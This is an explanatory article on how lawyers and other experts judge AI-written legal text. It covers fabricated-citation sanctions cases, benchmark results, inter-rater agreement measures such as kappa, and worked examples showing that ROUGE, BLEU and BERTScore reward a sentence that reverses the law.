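# Expert assessment of AI-generated text in law and other high-stakes fields

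## Judging text that has no answer key

Expert assessment of AI-generated text means having qualified people, such as lawyers or doctors, read what an AI system has written and judge whether it is good enough to use. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce prose on request. Professionals use them to draft memos, contracts, court filings and clinical notes. Most of this output can't be checked against an answer key, so someone has to read it and judge it, which raises the separate question of how far to trust that judgment.

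*Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in California, shows the decision in practice. The special master, a retired judge whom the federal court appointed to handle part of the case, described the events in his sanctions order (C.D. Cal. 2025). A lawyer for the plaintiff used several AI tools to produce an "outline" of legal research for a brief and sent it to colleagues at a second firm. They did not know that AI had written it and did not ask. They worked the material into a ten-page brief and filed it without checking the citations. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, including at least two to authorities that did not exist, and several quotations were invented. The special master found the brief persuasive, or at least intriguing, and looked up the cases. When he asked about two that he could not find, the lawyers deleted those two and refiled the brief with about half a dozen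 errors still in it.

The special master struck the briefs, refused the disclosure that the plaintiff wanted and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. The plaintiff paid none of this, but she lost the motion through no fault of her own. The invented material described the actual law fairly accurately, which the special master mentioned but gave no weight as a defence. That accuracy helps explain how the outline got past so many lawyers, because someone with a general knowledge of the area would have found little in it to object to.

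### Open-text answers

Looking up 27 citations is tedious but mechanical. Judging whether the outline was good legal research is a different kind of task, because the outline is an open-text answer. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of ways to grade legal writing, uses that term for free prose that applies law to facts, where no answer key can list every acceptable version.

The qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts, has one part with an answer key and one without. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) describe both parts in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*. The first has 50 questions, each with three options and one right answer, so a clerk with the key can mark it. In the second, candidates get two hours to write a legal judgment on a set of facts, and marking it requires examiners who know the law.

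Legal practice looks much more like the second part. In one task from a test of AI systems by the legal publisher Thomson Reuters (2026), a client has just received an antitrust complaint. The system gets only the complaint and has to pick out the facts that matter, research the law on each claim and defence, judge which defences might work and write the client a memo. Two competent lawyers would write different memos. They might lead with different defences, rely on different precedents or reach opposite but well-argued conclusions on a contested point. An expert can write a model answer, called a reference answer, but a soundly argued solution that departs from it is a defensible alternative, and a grader must not mark it wrong.

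The two formats also test different abilities. Nagl cites two findings on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Law students who had its help rose 29 percentile points on multiple-choice questions and not at all on essays. On the US bar exam, GPT-4 itself scored around the 42nd percentile on the essays and the 62nd overall. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the reason for the gap still applies. A multiple-choice question states the issue and lists the possible answers, while the writer of a memo has to find them, which is a good part of the work. So a high score on such questions is weak evidence that a system can write a memo.

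### High stakes and averages

A setting is high-stakes when errors have serious consequences and are hard to reverse, and those errors often affect someone who cannot check the work. A patient reading a discharge letter, for instance, can seldom tell whether the doses in it are right. For *A rapid evidence review of evaluation techniques for large language models*, Kelsall, Tan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 140 papers on language models in law, and they named bad advice and unfair judgments among the possible results of a poorly working system. The second most common use in those papers, at 31%, was answering legal questions, typically for laypeople, who are the least able to spot a wrong answer.

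Karp and colleagues describe the resulting standard in law as "always correct" rather than "correct on average". Taken literally, no human lawyer meets that standard either, but the contrast is useful for distinguishing between judging a tool and judging a single document. A firm choosing between two research tools can compare their average performance over hundreds of tasks, but a client relying on one memo needs that memo to be correct.

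*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on 413 research questions written by practising US attorneys. Each question has a list of yes-or-no criteria, about nine on average, that a correct answer must meet. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 85.4% of the available credit, but it met every criterion, with citations that checked out, on only 42.9% of the questions. Part of the gap between these two scores is arithmetic. If a system meets each of ten criteria 90% of the time, and its misses are independent of one another, it meets all ten only 35% of the time. Many of the misses were also serious, since about 41% of the failed answers did not meet at least one criterion of the highest weight.

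Newer models do better on the same test. On 5 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led its live leaderboard, Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), with 55.77% of answers fully correct. That figure appears to come from a 208-question portion of the test, so it is not strictly comparable with the earlier percentage. Two weeks later, the best pass rate on Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), which covers legal work with documents, spreadsheets and presentations, was 27.08%.

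Partial credit can also hide a cardinal error, a mistake serious enough to fail an answer regardless of its other merits. A memo that handles nine issues well but overlooks an expired filing deadline may earn most of the points, even though the client could lose the case because of that mistake.

### Fabricated citations

The fabricated citation is the familiar example of a serious error. It became widely known in 2023, when a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. In *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, an article for the non-profit Free Law Project, Hicks (2026) reports more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide that involve AI-fabricated material. Most concern people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

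The count comes from a database maintained by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. He includes cases where the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented content, plus a few where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database therefore omits fabrications that nobody noticed. The total grew from 712 at the end of December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) to 2,334 eleven months later (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

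The number of new cases may be falling, though. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third, and 117 so far for the fourth. The counts for recent quarters could still rise as Charlotin finds more cases. He credits better models for most of the decline and does not regard invented citations as a major problem.

He may well be right about citations, but fake citations are also the easiest error to catch, as Hicks's list of remedies shows. A free lookup tool will reveal that a case does not exist. If the case is real but does not support the point, someone has to read it carefully. If a later court has overturned it, the reader needs a citator, a service that tracks what has happened to a decision since. If the text includes a concession the client did not need to make, the only remedy on the list is a lawyer who knows the client and the case. A falling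 count of fake cases is poor evidence about these other errors, which can look like ordinary legal writing.

### Ways of evaluating, and who counts as an expert

People who have to judge open-text answers use a handful of methods:

- An automatic text score is a number that a program computes from the text by formula, usually its similarity to a reference answer (ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore are common ones).
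- An expert score is the grade that a qualified person gives after reading the answer.
- A qualitative assessment is an expert's reasoned description of what is right and wrong in the text, as distinct from a bare score.
- A rubric is a list of criteria, fixed before grading, against which a person or a program scores the answer.
- A pairwise comparison is a judgement of which of two answers to the same task is better.
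- A model grader is a language model that scores or compares answers, a method that researchers often call LLM-as-a-judge.

These methods can be combined. Drozdov and colleagues had attorneys write the rubrics and a model apply them. Each question took about four attorney-hours to build, which partly explains the appeal of methods that need less attorney time. But those methods are easy to misapply. Kelsall and colleagues found researchers using accuracy, a measure for tasks with a fixed right answer, to evaluate free-form text written by models.

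"Expert" is also a loose term, so a study that uses it should state its experts' field, jurisdiction and seniority. Field matters because a tax lawyer with thirty years of practice may know little more about asylum claims than an educated layperson. Jurisdiction matters because a sentence can be good law in one state and wrong in the next. Seniority is the easiest of the three to report. The Polish chamber sets requirements for all three. Its candidates need a law degree, a professional exam (as a judge, prosecutor, notary, attorney or legal counsel) and at least five years of experience in public procurement and civil law. The experts in *Legal Research Bench* were 15 practising US attorneys with an average of 15 years of experience. The average doesn't show whether the person who judged a family-law answer had ever practised family law.

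### What the agreement figures mean

A score from any grader can be judged by its reliability and its validity. Reliability is how little the score changes when the grader or the occasion changes. Validity is how well the evidence supports a particular use of the score, including whether the score measures the intended quality at all. A program that grades memos by word count would be perfectly reliable but useless as a measure of legal quality. Because validity depends on the use, a score that is good enough for ranking ten research tools may not justify relying on a particular memo.

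Studies usually report agreement between graders as one of three numbers.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, but not whether the scores are right. Suppose an expert gives four answers 2, 5, 8 and 11 points on the 18-point scale of German law exams, and a second grader gives them 5, 8, 11 and 14. The correlation is 1, although the second grader gives every answer three points too many. If the pass mark is 4, the expert fails the first answer and the second grader passes it. Nagl observes that this kind of error is harmless when answers are only ranked but decisive when they are graded pass or fail.

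The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers rather than the graders. In a 1968 study that Nagl cites, 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The ICC for a single professor was .58, so roughly two fifths of the variation did not come from differences between the essays. The average of all 17 professors reached a reliability of .96 because individual leanings largely cancel out, but few reviews can recruit that many professors. Some versions of the ICC also count differences in severity as variation from the graders, so a generous grader would lower the ICC.

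Kappa is for verdicts such as pass and fail. It measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Say two lawyers each pass or fail the same 100 answers:

| | Second lawyer passes | Second lawyer fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lawyer passes | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| First lawyer fails | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 85 answers, so raw agreement is 85%, which sounds reassuring. But both lawyers pass nearly everything, and two people who do that will agree most of the time whatever they read. If the first passed 90% of the answers at random and the second 85%, both would pass 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of them and both would fail 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%. Chance agreement is therefore 78%. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was available:

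κ = (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.07 / 0.22 ≈ 0.32

The low figure reflects real disagreement about which answers should fail. At least one of the lawyers failed 20 of the answers, but both failed only five of them. If the reviewers' job is to catch bad memos, those 20 matter far more than the 80 that both lawyers passed. For scales with more than two grades, researchers use a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

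Kappa depends on how often graders fail an answer, so readers need the pass rate to interpret it. Drozdov and colleagues had attorneys check 341 rubric items and reported 83.4% agreement, slightly less than in the example above, but a kappa of 0.644, about twice as high. The attorneys' majority vote passed only 67.7% of the items. With failures that common, chance would produce agreement only a little over half the time, so 83.4% is well above chance.

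## What makes a legal answer good

High agreement between graders is useful only if they are looking for the right things, so an evaluation must define a good legal answer. One starting point is IRAC, the order in which US law students learn to analyse a problem: issue, rule, application, conclusion. *Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) uses IRAC to work out what a judge would need from an AI system, and treats finding the right rule and applying it to the facts as the hardest steps. But a memo can follow all four steps and still be bad, for instance by ignoring the other side's best argument or leaving the client unsure what to do.

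### The parts of legal quality

Suppose a tenant asks whether her landlord can keep her deposit because of a stain on the carpet. A good answer has to do six things:

- State the law for the place where she lives and the date that matters. A rule from the next state, or one that the legislature has since repealed, is no help to her.
- Rely on authority that exists and is relevant. A real case about office leases may have no bearing on a flat.
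- Apply the law to her facts. If tenants don't have to pay for ordinary wear, the answer needs to consider how old the carpet was and how bad the stain is.
- Deal with the landlord's best reply, such as photographs of a spotless carpet on the day she moved in.
- Show judgement about what matters. If she has ten days left to object, the deadline should come before the history of deposit law.
- Be useful to the reader. The tenant needs to know what letter to send, while a lawyer who takes on her case needs the citations.

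People with legal training do notice most of these things. Sanchi and Novotná (2024), in *Towards Hybrid Evaluation Methodologies for Large Language Models in the Legal Domain*, report a case study of the factors that lawyers consider when they use language models. The "lawyers" were in fact law students on a course about AI in legal practice, as Novotná and Sanchi explain in *Směrem k hybridní metodě evaluace velkých jazykových modelů v právu*, their Czech slides on the study. Working in pairs, the students used ChatGPT, Bard, Copilot and similar tools to draft documents of their choice, including a lease, an employment contract and a lawsuit. They then wrote reports on how it went. The researchers labelled the passages that showed what the students found important and grouped the labels into themes. They ended up with 21 labels, which they had applied 175 times:

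| Theme | Mentions | Most common labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 105 | correct information (43), comprehensiveness (20), relevant statutory sections (18) |
| Practicality | 36 | usability (22), efficiency (6), basic orientation (5) |
| User experience | 16 | continuity (12) |
| Form | 14 | format (11), structure (3) |
| Language | 4 | style (2) |

Accuracy accounts for 60% of the mentions, but its label, "correct information", covers problems as different as Copilot calling the defendant a "counter-defendant" and Bard censoring the Czech word for "doesn't work" as if it were an obscenity. The students rarely commented on the language, perhaps because the prose was good enough. The counts don't measure importance, since a student who found ten small errors and one disastrous one would mention the small ones more often. Novotná and Sanchi warn that the group was small and homogeneous and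 the assignment very broad.

*Quality Metrics for AI at Justice Tasks*, from a lab at Stanford Law School, covers answers for a different reader, a member of the public with a legal problem. The lab started with 22 possible criteria and refined them through interviews and rating sessions with legal help experts and ordinary users. Many of the resulting criteria match the list above. An answer should fit the user's jurisdiction, cite primary sources, avoid generic advice and set out steps the user can take. The lab also wants plain language, empathy, a warning about possible mistakes and a suggestion to consult a local lawyer, most of which would be of little use to a partner reading an antitrust memo.

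The lab separates what an answer contains from whether the content is right. An answer meets the citation criterion if it cites primary law, and a trained program could check whether it does. Two separate criteria require that the answer not misrepresent the law and that it not misrepresent procedure, such as deadlines or eligibility rules. An answer with six citations and the wrong deadline would do well on coverage but badly on quality.

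Neither list has a criterion for counter-arguments. This omission makes sense for a lease or a first answer to a tenant, but would be a serious gap in a test of litigation memos. Both lists also give little coverage to judgement about what matters. The closest label in the student reports is "key information", with eight mentions.

### The right result on the wrong authority

An answer can reach the correct conclusion for a bad reason. For example, it may correctly tell a tenant that she can have her deposit back but rely on a statute that covers only commercial leases. If she quotes the statute in her letter, the landlord's lawyer will point out that it does not apply. The same reasoning may also produce a wrong result for another tenant. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats the correctness of the outcome and the reliability of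 the reasoning as separate problems for evaluators.

Liao (2026), in *Knowing the Form, Not the Function*, found that models' responses to legal test questions sometimes had the right answer without the governing authority, and sometimes had the authority but the wrong answer. Graders who look only at the answer will miss the first fault, so Liao recommends scoring answer and authority together. The questions were multiple-choice, which lets a model reach the right option by eliminating the others, so answer and authority may diverge less in free prose. Liao also did not aim to cover the latest models. A match on authority shows only that the answer names the right law, not that it argues well from that law.

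### Defensible alternatives

Suppose a statute lets a buyer return a car with a "serious" defect, and no court has decided whether a constant rattle counts. The reference answer concludes that it does. A candidate may conclude that it does not, because the car is safe and runs normally, without making a mistake, as long as the rest of the answer is consistent with that view.

German examination law gives candidates *Antwortspielraum*, or answer latitude. The Federal Constitutional Court introduced it in 1991, in two decisions on exams that control entry to a profession. As Rozek (2023) explains in *Prüfungsrecht als konkretisiertes Verfassungsrecht*, examiners may not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues for it consistently and with weighty reasons. The court based this rule on the freedom to choose an occupation. A candidate with a well-founded view on a disputed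 question should not suffer professionally just because the examiner disagrees.

The latitude applies only where the question leaves room for more than one view, and it does not guarantee a good grade. As Nagl notes, examiners can still take points off a defensible solution for weak arguments. A candidate can also apply a respectable minority view incorrectly. So a grader has to follow the argument before deciding whether a departure from the reference answer is a valid alternative or an error. A rubric can include the alternatives its author foresaw, though experts don't always agree on which views are defensible.

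### Follow-on errors and cardinal errors

A follow-on error is a step that is wrong only because an earlier step was wrong. For example, a memo about an unpaid debt might give the creditor three years to sue when the law allows six. The memo then reasons logically from that mistake, concluding that the claim expired last year and advising the creditor not to sue.

German courts let examiners deduct points for an error like the three-year mistake, but not penalise later steps again merely because they follow from it. The examiner decides how much the consequences still weigh, as Nagl reports from two administrative court rulings. A new mistake, such as naming the wrong court in the memo, counts separately.

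Counting an error only once is fair to a student, who may have reasoned well after one slip, but it doesn't help the creditor who gives up a valid claim because of that error. Anyone who evaluates AI-written text therefore has to decide whether to measure the system's reasoning or the document's fitness for use. Counting the error once helps a developer locate the fault in the limitation rule, but a lawyer deciding whether to send the memo should reject it.

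The three-year mistake would probably also be a cardinal error, since it is enough to make the advice useless. Formal requirements are a common source of such errors. Karp and colleagues explain that the Polish appeal chamber has to check many of them, and that some determine whether it should consider the facts of the dispute at all. If the appeal arrived too late, for instance, an elegant judgment on the merits is worthless. When three AI systems were tested on the chamber's written exam in 2025, the official committee failed all three judgments for cardinal errors and gave them between 8 and 37 points out of 100.

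Nagl reports that German examiners disagree about which mistakes are cardinal errors, meaning errors that should fail an answer on their own, and that writers on exam grading want examiners to decide this before they start grading. Otherwise, two graders could find the same mistake and reach opposite verdicts.

### Whether the argument won

Judges decide cases, so one could count the winning brief as the better one instead of assessing the writing directly.

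In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) considered and rejected judging a brief by whether it wins. The result also depends on the facts, how clearly the law favours one side, the judge's sympathies, and strategic choices that the drafter does not control, so a strong brief can lose and a weak one can win.

Suppose one side has the better brief in each of 100 disputes. The facts and the law settle 80 of them whatever the lawyers write, and the better brief wins the other 20. If the better brief is equally likely to be on the winning or losing side in those 80, it wins 40 of them, for a total of 60. Someone who picked the better brief by looking at who won would be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

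The match could be closer if strong cases attract good lawyers, but then the result would partly reflect the strength of the cases. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about grading methods. A method's scores may predict the winner only because they reflect the strength of the case, and a method that predicts the winner badly may still measure quality well.

Courts never rule on most legal text. A contract may go undisputed because it is well drafted or by luck, and if a client decides not to sue because of a memo, there is no court result to check the memo's advice against.

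Medicine sometimes has a better check. If an AI system reports a tumour on a scan, a biopsy can show whether there is one. To find out whether AI-written advice helps patients, researchers can randomly assign many patients to care with or without it and compare how they do. Random assignment evens out, on average, how ill the two groups were at the start, much as a legal study would need to even out the strength of the cases. The same experiment in law would need many similar disputes with clear results, which seems possible for evictions or benefit appeals but not for an antitrust claim.

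Even in medicine, outcomes are more informative about a large group than about one document. A patient can recover despite a wrong dose in the discharge letter or die after receiving excellent advice, so someone still has to read the letter to know whether it was right.

### How much is professional taste

If winning can't show which brief is better, a sceptic could say that legal quality is only lawyers' taste, since they both write the criteria and do the grading. German examination law is a good test of this objection because German courts have had to decide which parts of a grade they can overrule.

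Before 1991, according to Rozek, the Federal Administrative Court let examiners decide what was right or wrong, as long as they stayed within what scholars could seriously discuss. No general principle stopped them from marking a correct answer wrong, and the courts stepped in only for extreme misjudgements. The Constitutional Court ended this, and judges now check whether an answer was defensible, with the help of expert witnesses if necessary.

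When a candidate challenges an exam mark, German courts fully review whether the examiner marked a defensible statement as wrong, and they judge this by the state of legal scholarship. They leave it to the examiner to decide how persuasive and well organised the answer is, how much each point counts and which issues the task called for, and they intervene on those matters only for faults such as misreading the script, applying standards unevenly or relying on irrelevant considerations. The Bavarian state's lawyers published a 2018 decision on this, with a commentary, as Landesanwaltschaft Bayern's *Prüfungsrecht* (2018). A candidate had failed the second state exam, which German lawyers take after their practical training, and objected that the examiners had marked him down for leaving issues out. In one paper, for example, he had not discussed whether a football pitch is a normal use of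 land in a residential area. The Federal Administrative Court refused him leave to appeal because it was for the examiners to decide which issues the task called for.

A fair amount of this still supports the sceptic. Examiners still judge persuasiveness and emphasis, and by the court's own account their standards come largely from personal experience. "The state of legal scholarship" is also the opinion of lawyers, so the courts protect candidates from one examiner's taste more than from the profession's.

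But some parts of quality don't depend on taste. For example, the cases cited in a brief must exist, and some of those cited by the firms in *Lacey* did not. An evaluation should therefore report errors of this kind, and answers that no competent lawyer would defend, separately from grades for persuasiveness and style. Readers who disagree with the graders' taste can then still use the other results.

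### From text to score to decision

Graders who know what they are looking for still have to show that their scores measure it. Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), from the field of educational testing, treats validity as a judgement about what a score means and how people use it. It identifies two main threats to validity. A score can leave out part of the quality in question, as when a grader checks the citations in a memo and ignores the counter-arguments. It can also reflect something irrelevant, as when longer memos get higher marks whatever they contain.

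Michael Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), turned this into a procedure. The evaluator writes down every step from the performance to the decision and then looks for evidence for each one. Suppose a law firm has its attorneys grade 50 AI-written memos, gets an average of 80 out of 100 and wants to let junior lawyers rely on the tool. The argument has four steps:

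1. Scoring, from the text to the score. The firm needs evidence that the attorneys graded the law, the authority and the reasoning rather than the length or the polish.
2. Generalisation, from these scores to others like them. Different attorneys grading different memos on similar tasks should arrive at about the same average.
3. Extrapolation, from the test to real work. The test tasks may have come with tidy facts, while a client's file is incomplete and contradictory. Nagl, whose evidence comes mostly from exams, does not claim that it carries over to memos and contracts.
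4. Decision, from the score to the action. The firm has to show that 80 is good enough for this use, given what a mistake would cost and how likely a junior lawyer is to catch it.

Strong evidence for one step does not make up for a gap in another. A high kappa between the attorneys mainly supports the second step, and it would be just as high if they all rewarded confident prose. Testing 500 more memos of the same kind would not strengthen the third step. If the firm replaces its attorneys with a cheaper grader, such as a program that compares each memo with a reference answer, the firm needs new evidence from the first step onwards.

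## Why automatic text scores miss legal quality

Automatic text scores are among the cheapest ways for a firm to grade AI-generated text. Once someone has written one reference answer per task, a program can score thousands of memos in minutes. The scores are perfectly reliable but have a validity problem, which is easiest to see by calculating a few by hand.

### Counting shared words

ROUGE is a family of scores that researchers developed for summaries. The simplest, ROUGE-1, counts the words that a candidate answer shares with the reference answer and turns the count into two fractions:

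- precision = shared words / words in the candidate
- recall = shared words / words in the reference

A repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in both texts. A candidate could get perfect precision by consisting of one safe word, or perfect recall by including the whole dictionary, so studies usually report F1, which is high only when both fractions are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

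Suppose the reference answer is "The tenant must give notice within 30 days of the breach." Here are two candidates and their scores:

| Candidate | Right? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant must not give notice within 30 days of the breach. | No | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| The lessee has thirty days from the default to notify the landlord. | Yes | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |

The first candidate reverses the law. It contains all 11 words of the reference and one more, so precision is 11/12, recall is 11/11 and F1 is 0.96. The second candidate is correct, but of its 12 words, only "days" and two of the three uses of "the" match the reference. Precision is 3/12, recall is 3/11 and F1 is 0.26.

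ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words instead of single words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between. It gives these two candidates the same scores as ROUGE-1 does. Some set-ups drop very common words before counting. If "not" is one of them, the reversed sentence gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score.

BLEU comes from machine translation, where Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*, proposed it as an automatic way to evaluate translations. It works in three steps:

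1. For runs of one, two, three and four words, calculate the share of the candidate's runs that also occur in the reference (p1 to p4).
2. Take the geometric mean of the four shares.
3. Multiply by a brevity penalty (BP), which is 1 unless the candidate is shorter than the reference. If it is shorter, the penalty is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the candidate.

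BLEU = BP × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

For the reversed sentence, the four shares are 11/12, 9/11, 7/10 and 5/9, which give a score of 0.73. The correct paraphrase scores zero because it has no two-word run in common with the reference. Comparing single sentences is a slightly unfair test of BLEU, which pools the counts over a whole set of texts, and some versions adjust for zeros in single sentences. However, no such adjustment would rank the paraphrase above the reversed sentence.

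### Comparing embeddings

Word counts have an obvious weakness with synonyms. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, give the example of the reference "people like foreign cars", for which BLEU prefers "people like visiting places abroad" to "consumers prefer imported cars". Their alternative, BERTScore, compares embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a word in its context, and words that people use in similar ways tend to get similar lists. The usual measure of how similar two lists are is cosine similarity:

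cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths as vectors. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A value of 1 means both lists point in the same direction. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

BERTScore finds the most similar word in the candidate for each word in the reference and averages these similarities to get recall. It then does the same in the other direction to get precision:

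R = (1/|x|) × Σ (best cosine for each word of reference x)

P = (1/|y|) × Σ (best cosine for each word of candidate y)

F1 combines precision and recall as before. Because "lessee" can now match "tenant" and "thirty" can match "30", the correct paraphrase should score much higher than it did on ROUGE.

The reversed sentence is still a problem. If its 11 shared words match at 0.98, because the added "not" changes their context slightly, and "not" matches its closest word at 0.60, then precision is 0.95, recall is 0.98 and F1 is 0.96, the same as before. Zhang and colleagues also offer a version that gives more weight to rare words. This makes sense for technical terms, but it gives little weight to "not", which is one of the most common words in any legal text.

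BERTScores are also easy to misread because even unrelated sentences usually score well above zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest rescaling them to (score − b) / (1 − b), where the baseline b is the average score for random pairs of sentences. If b is 0.7, a raw score of 0.8 becomes 0.33.

Another common method turns each answer into a single embedding and reports the cosine similarity between the two embeddings. Adding or removing one "not" in a ten-page memo is therefore unlikely to change the score much.

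### From similarity to quality

The case against using these scores for legal text is usually some version of this argument:

1. An automatic text score measures similarity to a reference answer.
2. Legal quality is not similarity to a reference answer.
3. Therefore a high score does not show that an answer is good.

An automatic score that measures similarity can still be a reliable guide to legal quality if the two rise and fall together. People can rely on a thermometer that measures the height of a column of liquid because that height rises and falls with temperature. Critics of automatic scores therefore also have to show that similarity and quality diverge often enough to matter.

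If anything, Premise 1 overstates the scores' value, because much of what they measure is similarity of wording. "The landlord must repay the tenant" and "The tenant must repay the landlord" contain the same words, so ROUGE-1 gives them a perfect match. Zhang and colleagues tested this weakness on pairs of questions, only some of which had the same meaning. They measured how often a score ranks a true paraphrase above a false one, where guessing would give 0.5. On ordinary pairs, ROUGE-L reached 0.74 and BERTScore 0.76. On pairs with swapped words, such as flights from New York to Florida and from Florida to New York, ROUGE-L fell to 0.54, while BERTScore fell less, to 0.69.

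A ROUGE-1 score falls with the share of words that differ from the reference, regardless of their importance, so a single serious error lowers the score less in a longer document. For example, a 300-word discharge letter that matches the reference except for one wrong dose scores 0.997.

Automatic scores can agree poorly with lawyers' judgments of content. *Unlocking Legal Knowledge* (Rolshoven, Rasiah and colleagues, 2024) evaluates model-written headnotes, the short statements of legal points that accompany leading decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. Two lawyers graded 189 of them, three for each of 63 decisions, on accuracy, completeness, clarity and references to statutes and to parts of the decision. The lawyers worked from the official headnote, without the decision itself, and counted departures from it as faults. They were therefore also judging similarity to a reference,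 but by its content. Even so, ROUGE-L correlated only 0.26 with their scores. The other overlap scores and BERTScore did no better, with correlations as low as 0.14. Scores from a model grader, DeepSeek V3, also had a correlation of 0.26 with the lawyers' scores.

Unreliable scoring by the lawyers could explain part of the weak correlation. Only one of them was fluent in Italian, and the study doesn't report how well they agreed. But even if their scores were only as reliable as a single professor's in the 1968 essay study (0.58), a perfect measure of quality would correlate with them at about √0.58 = 0.76, far above 0.26.

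Whether premise 2 holds depends on the task. On a contested point, a defensible alternative may share little of the reference's wording and will then score badly. A headnote leaves less room for variation, and closeness to a careful official version should count for something. But even in a headnote, a departure can be an improvement. A third lawyer read six of the Swiss decisions in full and found that one model had cited the European Convention on Human Rights, which was relevant although the official headnote did not mention it. The same model cited the wrong law elsewhere. An overlap score does not distinguish between these two citations, because neither appears in the reference.

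### Adding more references

Writing several reference answers can raise the scores of correct answers that use different words, but it doesn't lower the scores of wrong answers that closely match a reference. BLEU allows multiple references because translators often choose different words for the same sentence. If the correct paraphrase about the lessee becomes a second reference, its score rises from 0.26 to 1, but the reversed sentence still scores 0.96 against the original reference.

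Extra references can also cause problems where the law is unsettled. Suppose the question about the rattling car gets two references, one for each view. BLEU counts a run of words as a match if it occurs in any of the references. A candidate that finds the defect minor and then lets the buyer return the car would match almost everywhere, although it contradicts itself. Each extra reference also takes expert time, which the score was supposed to save.

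### Ranking whole systems

A better defense of automatic scores is that developers mostly want to know which of several systems is best. A score that is wrong about many single texts might still rank the systems correctly, because its errors cancel out over hundreds of texts.

Automatic scores work well in translation when they are averaged over many sentences. *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) reports an early test in which BLEU correlated 0.99 with the ratings of English speakers. The test covered only three systems and two human translators, and including the humans probably made the ranking easier to get right. Zhang and colleagues used far more systems, from a 2018 competition. For translations into English, BLEU's correlation with human judgments of whole systems was at least 0.97 for six of the seven languages and 0.66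 for Turkish. For single sentences, the correlations were between 0.15 and 0.42. Averaging clearly helped, although the two sets of figures use different formulas, which exaggerates the gap.

There is less evidence for legal documents, and most of it is thin. Three studies let one compare rankings of systems:

- Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Quality Evaluation Methods for Text Summarization*, had master's students in computing and engineering rate summaries of 30 patents by five systems. Patents are legal documents, but the raters were not lawyers.
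- Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *CaseGen*, had three legal experts grade 600 texts based on Chinese court cases. Three models had each drafted a defence statement, a statement of facts, the court's reasoning and a judgment for 50 cases. The experts agreed moderately, with kappas between 0.43 and 0.54.
- Nagl, Elganayni and colleagues (2025), in *CourtPressGER*, had models write press releases about rulings of Germany's highest courts. Three annotators, including a licensed attorney, ranked the drafts from ten set-ups together with the court's own release, without knowing which was which. They did this for 14 rulings.

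The table gives rank correlations, which compare only how the automatic scores and the human judges order the systems. Some of the figures for the patents and press releases are derived from the systems' published averages.

| Texts | Systems ranked | ROUGE | BERTScore | Model grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent summaries (overall quality) | 5 | 0.70 (ROUGE-L) | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Chinese case documents | 3 | 0.38 (ROUGE-L) | 0.25 | 0.75 |
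| German press releases | 10 | 0.90 (ROUGE-1) | 0.25 | 0.94 |

The model graders come out ahead in all three rows, but by less than it appears. The patent study compared five systems, which make ten pairs. ROUGE-L put two pairs in the wrong order, and the model grader, GPT-4, put one in the wrong order. Nguyen and colleagues found that none of ROUGE's correlations with the raters was statistically significant. The model grader's 0.75 in the Chinese study matches the average of four rankings, one per task, of only three models each. The grader ranked the models correctly on two tasks and got one pair wrong on each of the other two. These results can't be compared with the 0.26 in the Swiss study, which apparently concerns single headnotes.

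ROUGE's 0.90 for the press releases supports the averaging argument. The ten set-ups ranged from GPT-4o to a small model whose drafts came last or nearly last for most rulings, and counting matching words was enough to distinguish the strong set-ups from the very weak ones. This is probably less useful today, when a firm is choosing between systems that all write fluent legal prose.

BERTScore did badly on the same drafts largely because of one system. Nagl and colleagues had trained a small model, Teuken, on the courts' press releases. It got the highest BERTScore (0.80), but the annotators gave it an average rank of 10.2 out of 11. Its published score has fewer decimals than the others, so rounding may have raised it. Without this system, BERTScore's correlation rises to 0.57.

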